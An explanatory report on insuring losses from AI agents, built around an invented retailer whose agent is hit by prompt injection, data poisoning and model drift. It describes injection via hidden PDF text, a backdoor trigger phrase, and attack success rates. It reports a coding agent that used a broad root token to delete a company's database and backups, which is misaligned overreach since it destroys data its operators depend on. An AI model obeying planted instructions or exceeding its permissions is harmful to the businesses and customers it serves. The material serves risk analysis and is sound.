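| Group | How AI contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The AI system's own error causes the harm | A truck-crash victim alleged that a driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related | The loss arises from how people manage or describe AI | Shareholders alleged that executives had misled them about AI |
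| AI-accelerated | AI helps a criminal | Arup, an engineering firm, lost £20 million in 2024 after a deepfake video call deceived an employee |
| AI-dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the damage worse | A retailer's warehouses went back to paper after an outage, and staff picked the wrong products |

None of these is clearly a case of prompt injection, poisoning or drift. Most losses from the three perils would belong in the direct group, because the AI system takes the wrong action. But a claims handler seeing a series of false refunds at Larkfield might well record them as fraud.

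Allianz Commercial is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros, and it expects that cases like the truck crash and the shareholder suits could cost insurers around $100 million. That figure can be read in its press release as the total for all such cases, but Hinton takes it as the cost of each. Either way, it is a forecast and shouldn't be entered in a loss history as a paid claim.

Shareholder suits are the clearest sign of growth. Allianz Commercial reports seven AI-related securities class actions in the US in 2023, 16 in 2025, and 22 in 2026 by August. However, the first two figures come from Cornerstone Research and the last from The D&O Diary, so some of the increase may reflect different definitions.

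Most other insurance data that lists AI as a cause concerns criminals who use it. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that businesses told the broker Marsh about more cyber incidents as AI made attacks faster and larger. The FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025. Criminals can use a deepfake call to rob a company that has no AI of its own, so an estimate of prompt injection losses should exclude all of this money.

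Professional liability claims relate a little more closely to deployers' own mistakes. In a survey by the broker EPIC, underwriters reported that AI claims were emerging against lawyers (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Courts have already punished law firms for filing citations that an AI system invented, but such output errors can occur without an attacker or model drift.

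### Losses that leave no record

Larkfield's mattress problem could cost it money for a year without appearing in any of the five kinds of record. The agent keeps writing polite, plausible replies and never crashes. Trout and colleagues warn that such silent failures are common with agents. Customers who get undue refunds don't complain, no journalist hears about it, nobody sues, and each wrong refund is far below the retention. If Larkfield eventually notices the loss, it will probably attribute it to a bad year for returns.

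Data leaks are harder to hide than model drift because breach-notification laws require companies to tell the people affected. The notice may still leave out the cause, such as a prompt hidden in white text in a PDF. Public counts therefore likely include more leaks than cases of drift, even if drift costs companies more, and insurers can't use them to rank the three perils by frequency.

Further AI-related cases go unidentified because insurers record claims under headings such as cyber, product liability or crime, and most are not yet set up to track AI as a cause, as Hinton reports from the Allianz study. Employees also use AI tools without permission, so the policyholder may not know that AI was involved. Allianz is developing a way to code claims by cause across all its types of policy.

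Many disputes settle out of court, which keeps some of the most informative cases out of the public record, and a suit that does reach judgment may take years. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders conceal damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report severe incidents with high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to the authorities.

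Press attention distorts trends as well as totals, since reporters look harder for AI stories when the public is interested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for this by adding Google search trends to its model. It also allows for the days or months that can pass between an event and its report, because otherwise incident counts for the most recent months always look too low. Atherton notes that some incidents the AIID logged in autumn 2025 had surfaced late.

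The same study divides the number of incidents by a measure of activity. For self-driving cars, it uses the miles driven, which California records. For deepfakes, it uses a rough substitute, the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. An insurer would need a similar measure to calculate the frequency of incidents involving AI agents, but nobody keeps a public record of how many e-mails they read or how many refunds they approve.

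The size of the undercount is hard to estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched the OECD's news monitor for data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks, and found three in one period and four in another. Verizon, a telecoms company, compiles a yearly breach report from data contributed by police, forensic firms and insurers. The 2025 edition recorded 927 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance, 117 of them at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, but its totals do not show how many of the attacks involved AI. If all 117 did, the OECD monitor would have recorded about one in thirty, but if only four did, it could have recorded them all.

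Many of these studies share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Allianz Commercial cites an MIT count of AI incidents that rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. MIT's tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which Kenneally and AIUC also used. If the database's contributors miss a type of failure, all of these studies are likely to miss it.

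### What the data can and cannot estimate

Suppose an underwriter tries to price Larkfield's prompt-injection cover from the catalogue of agent incidents. It contains two such incidents from real use in 22 months. Suppose also that 100,000 companies ran exposed agents throughout that time, which is an invented figure. The frequency would be

2 ÷ (100,000 × 22/12) ≈ 0.000011 a year,

or one loss per company every 92,000 years or so. At Larkfield's average of $40,000 a loss, the expected loss is 44 cents a year. But if only one loss in a thousand becomes public, it is $436. Chance alone adds more uncertainty, because a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. A different guess at the number of exposed companies would move the answer again. Public data cannot supply a frequency per policy, then, not even to the nearest factor of a hundred.

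Severity is also hard to estimate. The large public figures come mostly from listed companies that had to inform their investors, as Unity and Zillow did, or from frauds big enough to make headlines. Averaging them would greatly overstate a typical loss at a furniture shop. Claims files, meanwhile, omit losses below the retention. Even in cyber insurance, a much older market, insurers pay for only 1% to 10% of the economy's total cyber losses, according to estimates that Trout and colleagues cite. Similar events can also differ widely in cost. Allianz Commercial found that a ransomware attack in which criminals steal and encrypt data can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim detects and contains early.

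The data is more useful for setting minimums, because a confirmed case proves that a loss of that kind and size can happen. That is enough to justify naming it in a policy. Large changes within one source can also be informative. In the catalogue of agent incidents, cases without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in January to October 2026, while cases with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. More reporting may explain some of that difference, but a deployer still has good reason to ask for a policy that covers an agent's own mistakes as well as attacks on it.

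Calculating a real claim frequency would require insurers to pool their claims and record how much each policyholder used AI. Large cyber insurers set up a shared data service, CyberAcuView, in 2021, and Trout and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. US antitrust law permits insurers to pool claims data. Trout and colleagues write that the main obstacle is competition, because an insurer with data on a new risk hopes to price it better than its rivals. They expect that advantage to be brief for AI because the data goes out of date within months. Pooled data would go out of date just as quickly, so underwriters would still need a way to estimate losses from systems too new to have a record.

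## Which insurance policies pay for these losses?

Most companies' insurance predates AI agents, so an AI loss usually ends up as a claim under a policy written for something else. Whether that policy pays can depend on two or three words. Three of Larkfield's invented losses show which words matter:

- The planted PDF makes the agent e-mail out 20,000 customer records, which costs $265,000, and issue false refunds, which cost another $15,000.
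- The secret phrase in the training chats costs $285,000, including $108,000 in false refunds.
- The drifting fraud filter misses twice as many stolen-card orders for six months, at an extra cost of $300,000.

Suppose Larkfield holds five kinds of policy. Insurers word their policies differently, so the table shows only the likely result under common terms, before retentions and limits.

| Policy | Words that decide | Planted PDF | Secret phrase | Fraud filter |
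|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | "Unauthorised access", "security failure" | Probably pays for the leak | Open to dispute | Nothing |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | "Wrongful act" in work for clients | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Crime | Loss resulting "directly" from fraud | May pay for the refunds | May pay for the refunds | Probably nothing |
| General liability | Bodily injury, physical damage | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
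| Affirmative AI liability | AI error that harms somebody else | Probably pays for the lawsuit | Nothing | Nothing |

A cyber policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers, letters to customers, lost income and lawsuits after a hack or leak. These payments often depend on terms such as "security failure" and "unauthorized access", whose definitions vary between policies, according to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026). Larkfield lets customers send attachments like the PDF, and the agent looked up the records with its own valid login, so an insurer could argue that nobody gained unauthorised access. Larkfield could reply that the PDF's author had no right to see the records and used the agent to get them.

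In a discussion published by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, David Anderson warned that insurers might refuse such a claim under older cyber policies, because a clever prompt can make a chatbot disclose private data without any malware or breach. Larkfield would have a stronger claim if its policy also covers a "privacy event", since some definitions of that term include any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, however it happened.

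The poisoning claim is weaker because the fraudster only chatted with Larkfield's staff, as any customer may, and Larkfield itself put the chats into the training set. Even if the insurer accepts that this was a security failure, it may not pay the whole bill. Larkfield chose to take the agent offline, so it recovers the $72,000 for the interruption only if the policy covers voluntary shutdowns. A policy that pays to restore damaged data may not pay the $45,000 to build a new model. That gap could matter in many poisoning claims, because poisoning often requires full retraining, according to a report by the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM (Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*).

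Larkfield has no cyber claim over the fraud filter, because the criminals placed their orders through the public website and the filter ran as built.

Technology E&O insurance covers claims by clients over a wrongful act, usually a negligent error or omission, in the technology or services a company supplies. Larkfield's three losses involve no such client. If Larkfield sold the fraud filter to other shops and failed to notice the drift, those shops could sue, and an E&O policy would probably cover their claims but not Larkfield's own losses from the same drift.

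Crime insurance covers money lost to fraud, usually only if the loss results directly from the fraud. An insurer might argue that the refunds resulted directly from the agent's decision to pay and only indirectly from the fraudster's text. Many crime policies do cover payments made under deception, but insurers wrote that cover with tricked employees in mind, and Larkfield would have to show that an agent counts as one. Leung and colleagues describe a related uncertainty about whether AI-generated content is a "direct" communication. The stolen-card orders were also fraud, but crime policies commonly exclude losses on card payments.

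General liability insurance covers claims against the policyholder for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The standard US form limits property damage to tangible property and excludes electronic data from that definition, so leaked addresses and a spoiled model don't count as property damage.

### Attacked or merely mistaken

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor, was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes. It misused a root API token, a digital key with very broad permissions, and deleted the data with a single command. The disruption lasted 30 hours.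 According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), the founder and the company's infrastructure provider later said they had recovered the data.

Nobody had attacked PocketOS. One expert told Security Magazine that Cursor "was handed the keys". *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show a weakness in cyber insurance, whose wording assumes an intruder. If a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, the event may not trigger the policy.

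If someone had planted the deletion command in a bug report and the agent had obeyed it, PocketOS would have had the same outage and repair bill. But it could have claimed for a security failure, because an outsider would have caused the loss on purpose. A policy that pays only for attacks would not cover agents' own mistakes, which make up most of the reported failures in real use.

According to Morgan Lewis, a cyber policy may still pay for an agent's mistake if it causes an event that the policy covers, such as a network interruption. Some policies also cover "system failure", an unplanned outage not caused by an attack. If the car rental companies had sued PocketOS over lost bookings, its technology E&O policy might have applied, because they were its clients.

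In another Lowenstein Sandler discussion, Jeremy King, a lawyer in the firm's insurance recovery group, says he and his colleagues would argue that a typical cyber policy covers attacks an AI system carries out on its own, since the trigger isn't necessarily a human attacker. That argument would do little for PocketOS, because the agent had permission to be in the system. The same coverage question would arise if a human employee had made the same mistake with the same key.

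### Which year's policy pays

Larkfield's poisoning loss runs across three policy years if its insurance renews every 1 July.

| Event | Date | Policy year |
|---|---|---|
| First poisoned chat | April 2025 | 2024–25 |
| First false refund | January 2026 | 2025–26 |
| Larkfield discovers the phrase | September 2026 | 2026–27 |

For crime policies and the first-party parts of cyber policies, the relevant policy is often the one in force when the loss is discovered, which suggests 2026–27. Most E&O and cyber liability cover is "claims-made", so the relevant policy is the one in force when somebody first makes a claim against Larkfield. For general liability, it is usually the one in force when the injury or damage happens.

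A policy that covers losses discovered while it is in force suits poisoning, because the damage can stay hidden for a long time. But the policy may exclude anything that began before a set retroactive date. Suppose Larkfield changed insurers in July 2025, with no gap between policies, and the new policy's retroactive date was the day it started. The first poisoned chat came three months earlier, so the new insurer may refuse the claim. The old insurer may also refuse, because Larkfield discovered the loss after the old policy had expired.

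A poisoning clause should therefore state whether the event happens at the first bad chat, the training run or the first false refund. The rules also mean that if Larkfield's insurer added an AI exclusion at renewal in July 2026, the exclusion would apply to a loss discovered two months later, even though the attack began under a policy that didn't mention AI.

### Silent cover

A policy that neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses may still cover them, which is called silent cover. Larkfield's cyber and crime claims both depend on it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary policies covered AI losses for years because they didn't exclude them. Under silent cover, the customer can't be sure of being paid, and the insurer may have to pay for a risk it didn't include in the premium.

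Insurers faced a similar problem with "silent cyber", when companies claimed for cyber losses under policies that had not anticipated them. Many did so after the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017. Lloyd's of London then told its insurers to state in their property policies whether they covered cyber losses. Some excluded them, and a separate market for cyber insurance grew.

Leung and colleagues think silent AI cover is harder to sort out than silent cyber, where the usual question is whether a cyber event caused some other loss. An AI system may be the cause of a loss, the criminal's tool, the product that failed, or incidental to the loss. In the PDF case, Larkfield's agent was both the criminal's tool and the product that failed.

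Cyber insurers have mostly responded by confirming cover. Salangsang describes policy amendments (endorsements) stating that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. Hinton reports that Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, has confirmed wording on AI-driven attacks in its cyber and technology E&O policies. However, the research organisation RAND found that most insurers remained silent on AI. Confirmed cover can be small. Salangsang says a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of it for an AI claim.

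Even an endorsement that confirms cover for an "AI-driven attack" might not help Larkfield, because its attacker could have typed the white text by hand. Larkfield needs an endorsement that covers criminals exploiting the customer's AI, rather than criminals using AI themselves.

### What insurers have excluded

Liability insurers, by contrast, are moving to exclude losses from generative AI. Most US general liability insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, they have been able to add any of three ISO exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes their scope.

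| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms would not change what Larkfield recovers for its three losses, because general liability insurance would pay nothing for those losses even without them. The forms would matter if the agent caused an injury, for example if it wrongly told a customer that a wardrobe needn't be fixed to the wall and the wardrobe fell on a child. General liability insurance is meant to cover such accidents, and CG 40 47 could remove that cover.

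Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can "create content or responses", with text, images, audio, video and code as examples. Larkfield's agent clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue over whether Larkfield's fraud filter does, because it produces only a score, which may not be a "response". Insurers' definitions also differ. The Insurer (2025) found no earlier definition that closely resembled Verisk's.

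The US insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that leaves less room for argument. Written for directors' and officers' (D&O), E&O and fiduciary liability policies, it applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", and to statements about AI and breaches of AI laws. Policyholder Pulse notes that Berkley's definition of AI starts from "any machine-based system", which is broad enough to include the fraud filter. The exclusion applies no matter who uses the AI. If other shops sued Larkfield over its tampered plug-in, an insurer with this wording might refuse the claim because the criminal had used a chatbot to write the malicious code.

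### Filed exclusions and applied ones

US insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, searched those filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that there were none in mid-2025 and that every state except Minnesota now has at least one.

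A record is one filing in one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records without adding it to a single policy. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), treats the records as commercial general liability (CGL) policies, but the number of filings doesn't show how many policies include the form. The number of policies could be far higher or lower than 2,369. The search also missed most of the surplus lines market, where insurers cover unusual risks and don't have to file their wording in the same way.

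Kenneally, who hopes to sell AI risk data, makes the same distinction. "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented," she told Hinton. But she also said in that interview that most companies had lost protection without knowing it, a claim that can't be established from filings alone.

By April 2026, several very large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed the ISO exclusion forms or their own versions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, says in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that wider use will probably follow, and that better evidence will come as policies renew. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but his firm sells cover for the losses they exclude.

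Companies that lose cover may struggle to replace it. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI product for contractors among "admitted" policies, which come from state-licensed insurers and have filed terms. Several AI policies are available in the surplus lines market, but customers there usually have less protection if the insurer fails. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

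### How far does "arising out of" reach?

CG 40 47 excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* adds "or attributable to" when describing the form. Neither phrase requires AI to be the main cause.

Suppose the fallen wardrobe also came without the bracket that fixes it to the wall. The insurer will say that the injury arose out of the agent's bad advice. Larkfield will reply that the customer couldn't have fixed the wardrobe anyway, so the accident would have happened without the agent. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage raises a similar problem for a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does everything else conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

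ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains that courts usually read a policy's promises broadly and its exclusions narrowly, which favors policyholders. An insurer may also have to defend an entire lawsuit if only some of the allegations concern AI. If the complaint mentions both the advice and the missing bracket, the insurer might therefore have to pay for Larkfield's lawyer, even if it later refuses to pay damages. Larkfield's chances are worse if the family blames only the chatbot.

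Lyons warns that the exclusions could lead to a new generation of disputes over what they exclude. In July 2026 McMullin told Jergler that nobody yet knew how broad insurers would make the exclusions.

In 2026 a Delaware judge, Sheldon Rennie, decided that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children. General liability policies cover accidents, and the judge found that the lawsuits described deliberate acts (Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026)). The case did not involve an AI exclusion, but an insurer could use the same reasoning to argue that a company chose how its AI agent behaves, so the resulting harm was not an accident.

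The law firm Barnes & Thornburg criticises the ruling and sees no clear reason to treat the intentional design of software differently from the intentional design of other products. Prompt injection also differs from the Meta case, because Larkfield never intended its agent to obey the PDF, whereas the court held that Meta had intended the features that kept users engaged.

### Policies that name AI

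Affirmative cover expressly includes losses caused by AI. Leung and colleagues list the following products, with the limits that some of the sellers advertise.

| Product | Start | Advertised cover |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL, endorsement to cyber policies | October 2024 | Generative AI risks |
| Armilla, AI liability | April 2025 | Model errors and agent failures, up to $25 million |
| AIUC, AI agent liability | July 2025 | Invented answers, intellectual property infringement and data leaks, up to $50 million |
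| Coalition, endorsement to cyber policies | 2025 | AI-related security failures |
| Testudo, AI liability | January 2026 | Claims by others over generative AI |
| HSB (part of Munich Re), AI liability | March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses |

AIUC combines the insurance with a technical standard and an independent audit, in which testers try to make the agent leak data or act dangerously. The price depends partly on how safe the agent proves to be. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a sales agent that accidentally exposes customers' personal information, which is similar to Larkfield's leak.

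Testudo's planned terms are the most specific. Its claims-made policy was to cover other people's financial losses from errors in AI output, defamation and infringement claims, bodily injury, property damage, and unintentional disclosure of protected information. Bodily injury and property damage are among the claims that CG 40 47 excludes, so the policy could restore cover for the fallen wardrobe. It would probably also pay the $90,000 to settle the lawsuit over the leak. It would not reimburse Larkfield's own losses, because every item listed is a liability to others.

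Larkfield might also have trouble buying it. Independent Agent reports that Testudo wanted customers who add a vendor's AI, such as a customer-service chatbot, to their own operations. But before its launch, Testudo ruled out developers and vendors that modify a foundation model for a particular application. Larkfield is a furniture shop, but it trained the rented model on its own chats, so it should get a written answer on whether it is eligible before it pays a premium.

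Coalition also sells a deepfake endorsement, announced in December 2025. Andrews reports in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that it provides forensic analysis, legal help to get a fake removed, and crisis communications. A company that bought this endorsement as its "AI cover" would not be covered for prompt injection, poisoning or drift.

An AI policy bought on top of a cyber policy can also overlap with it. Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for prompt injection, with AI policies paying for what cyber wording leaves out. Larkfield's leak costs $265,000, of which $175,000 goes on investigators, lawyers, letters and customer support, all costs that cyber policies normally cover. Both policies might cover the remaining $90,000, a settlement, and each insurer could say the other should pay first. Kenneally notes that some AI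 products avoid this with fixed rules for dividing a loss between the two policies.

None of these liability policies would cover Larkfield's losses from its fraud filter, since the filter harmed only Larkfield. Munich Re's aiSure, which backs a promise of accuracy, suits that kind of loss better.

### The map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues' matrix, the broadest survey of this market, maps AI threats to insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 cells and settled disagreements by discussion.

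| Position | Cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

All three perils look well covered. Eight products are coded as explicitly covering data poisoning, seven as covering model drift and five as covering prompt injection. Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and aiSure have this code for all three, and AXA XL's endorsement has it for data poisoning.

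These codes describe what insurers advertise, and a phrase as general as "AI agent failure" can be enough for an affirmative code. Leung and colleagues call the affirmative total an upper bound and expect a study of actual policy wordings to find substantially less cover. For example, aiSure is coded affirmative for prompt injection, but a guarantee of a model's accuracy may well pay nothing if a highly accurate model sends 20,000 addresses to a stranger.

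The rules for counting exclusions are much stricter. Leung and colleagues count only three threats as excluded by the Verisk forms, because the public wording directly captures only those, but they warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" could capture many more. Under the same rules, Berkley's form has 39 exclusions. The matrix's loose rules for cover and strict rules for exclusions may both make insurers look more willing to pay than they are.

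A cell also doesn't show whose loss the product covers. Drift has seven affirmative codes, but some of those are for liability policies, which would cover losses to Larkfield's clients, if it had any, but not Larkfield's own $300,000 loss.

The codes also do not indicate which losses are common. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Drift had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three codes. Drift rarely makes the news, so the lack of recorded incidents does not mean that it is harmless. Insurers may even find it easier to sell cover for drift, since they can define the loss themselves and there is no public record of expensive claims to deter them.

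Salangsang advises companies to check each of their policies against a worst-case AI scenario before they renew. Larkfield could send its insurers descriptions of the three losses from the start of this section and ask each insurer to mark the clause under which it would pay.

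## How do underwriters estimate how often an attack will lead to a claim?

For fire or burglary, an underwriter can divide past claims by past policies. Attacks on AI systems have produced too few claims for that. Xu, Dai and colleagues point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that AI agents have no history of closed claims yet. Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) cites the same gap as a reason to test each customer's system, a service Armilla sells.

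### What a clean record proves

Suppose an insurer has covered 300 agents like Larkfield's for a year each without a claim. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with any claim rate up to about 1% a year. If every policy has a yearly chance p of a claim, the chance of 300 claim-free years is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n after n trials with no events.

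A claim rate of 1% would be ordinary for cyber insurance. US insurers had about 4.37 million cyber policies in force in 2024 and received nearly 50,000 claims, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. That is about 1.1 claims per 100 policies, so 300 claim-free policy-years would be little evidence that the AI policies were safer than ordinary cyber policies. The insurer would need 3,000 claim-free policy-years to bring the upper bound on the claim rate down to 0.1%.

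Such comparisons also depend on what counts as a claim. In the same data, insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without paying and 9,941 with a payment. An underwriter who compared the number of paid AI claims with the number of all cyber claims filed would make AI look several times safer than it is.

The 300 policies also have to cover similar risks. Xu and colleagues argue that agents are comparable only if they have a defined role and fixed permissions, and that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. Larkfield's agent, which answers customers and can refund up to $500, could reasonably be grouped with other shops' agents, but not with an agent that trades shares, even if both ran on the same model.

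Old records quickly become less useful. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would be about eight times longer by the end of a one-year policy. Longer tasks give an agent more documents to read and more actions to take. Suppose the insurer collected its 300 policy-years by covering 100 companies for three years, but only the systems covered in the last six months resemble today's. It then has 50 useful policy-years, and the upper bound rises to 3/50, or 6%.

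Claim frequency can change quickly even in an established market. The number of US cyber claims rose almost 40% in 2024, while the number of policies hardly changed. Lawsuits provide evidence even later because, as Armilla notes, courts rule on harm from models that companies deployed years earlier.

Insurers have estimated risks with very little data before. Early insurers of nuclear power put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found this estimate was the right order of magnitude, while a government report's estimate of one in 20,000 was not. They give some of the credit to the insurers' engineers, who inspected the plants. Underwriters of AI agents can similarly base a first estimate on how the system works.

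### From hostile input to claim

A hostile input is a message, document or web page that contains an attack. It leads to a claim only if the attack works, the agent does something valuable to the attacker, and the loss exceeds the retention. To estimate the number of claims a year, underwriters multiply the yearly number of hostile inputs by the share that meets each condition in turn. The figures below are invented.

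| Factor | Best guess | Left after this step | Could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs met in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Share that succeed | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Share of successes that reach a valuable action | 5% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Share of those losses that exceed the retention | 20% | 0.1 | 2 |

This underwriter expects 0.5 losses a year and assumes that four in five will stay below the $10,000 retention, which leaves 0.1 claims a year, or one every ten years. Larkfield's first example also had 0.5 losses a year, but each of those losses was $15,000 or more.

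*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides attacks into steps in a similar way, though its attackers use AI as a tool. For each step it asks for a minimum and a maximum probability as well as a best estimate. The last column of the table does the same job here. If the four errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

exp √(ln²20 + ln²10 + ln²3 + ln²2) ≈ 54.

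The true frequency could therefore be up to 54 times lower or higher than 0.1 claims a year, or between one claim in 540 years and five claims a year. Knowing the success rate exactly would reduce that factor of 54 to about 26, and knowing the number of hostile inputs exactly would reduce it to about 14.

On these guesses, the number of hostile inputs is the least known factor and the one laboratories cannot measure. Larkfield can count the suspicious attachments its filter catches, but not the ones it misses. It might learn more by having someone read a random sample of a few thousand attachments than by paying for another round of attacks on the model.

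The success rate has to cover the same inputs as the count. Most of the 10,000 would probably be copies of old tricks, whereas testers write attacks they expect to work. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tried prompt injection on customer-service agents and estimated success rates of 26.5% for DeepSeek, 22.5% for GPT-5 and 14.0% for Gemini. An underwriter who multiplied 10,000 by the lowest of these rates would expect 1,400 successes a year instead of 10. The study also had to adjust its rates for the type of business and for who judged whether an attack had succeeded. Two applicants' raw test results may differ for those reasons alone.

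A single success rate can also hide differences between types of attack, which matter most to the price. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted instructions on five models that produce compliance documents, and the average success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for a small Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5's average combined a 2% success rate for attempts to steal data with a 45% rate for attempts to falsify the output. If Larkfield's agent behaved similarly, 10.7% would be much too high for leaks and much too low for refunds based on false information. The underwriter should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of loss.

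### One attacker, many tries

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This assumes that every target is equally weak. Suppose the attack succeeds on 10% of tries against one company in ten and never succeeds against the other nine. The average is still 1% per try, so a one-try test cannot distinguish the two cases. But after 100 tries against each company, the attacker has almost certainly broken into the weak tenth and nowhere else, so the chance of success against a random company is only about 10%.

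Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how an attack's success rate rises with repeated attempts. They studied jailbreaks, but the mathematics would suit prompt injection too. They make many attempts on each target and fit a beta distribution to the spread of success rates. The share of targets that withstand N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many targets are very hard to break. From 100 attempts per target, their best method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

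Suppose 40% of targets have fallen after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.6 × (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.4 ≈ 76%.

If all targets were equally weak, it would be over 99%. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues warn that their forecasts may fail if the mix of targets changes, which happens whenever a provider updates its model.

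If one fraudster finds wording that works and uses it 26 times, Larkfield has 26 successful inputs but probably makes one claim. An underwriter can avoid treating these as 26 independent events by counting attackers and the tries each one makes.

### What a poisoning model would need

For poisoning, the natural unit to count is a training run, because bad data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The expected number of claims would be the number of runs multiplied by the chances and shares below.

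| Input | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs a year | Larkfield's own records | The provider's runs |
| Chance that an attacker gets data into a run | A comment planted on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance | How many people try, and how often they succeed with private data such as customer chats |
| Chance that the data plants a lasting backdoor | Experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters | Results for the largest commercial models |
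| Chance that somebody uses the backdoor during the policy | Nothing | How long attackers wait, and how many give up |
| Share of losses above the retention | Costs of comparable frauds | A confirmed loss from malicious poisoning |

Trout and colleagues know of only proof-of-concept attacks that could poison many developers' training at once, and none of these lasted or caused a major loss. Without an estimate of how many people attempt such attacks, an underwriter could arrive at almost any figure for how often they lead to a claim.

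A clean claims record is weaker evidence of low risk for poisoning than for injection. Larkfield had no false refunds from the secret phrase in 2025, although the backdoor was in its model from June. An insurer that counted 2025 as a claim-free year would have missed poisoning that had already happened.

An underwriter can still rank applicants by how easily strangers could interfere with their training data. A company that trains a model on its own product manuals gives them little chance to do so, whereas Larkfield trains on conversations that anybody can start. Provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from, would let the underwriter tell the two apart and would later help Larkfield prove a claim.

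### What underwriters ask and test

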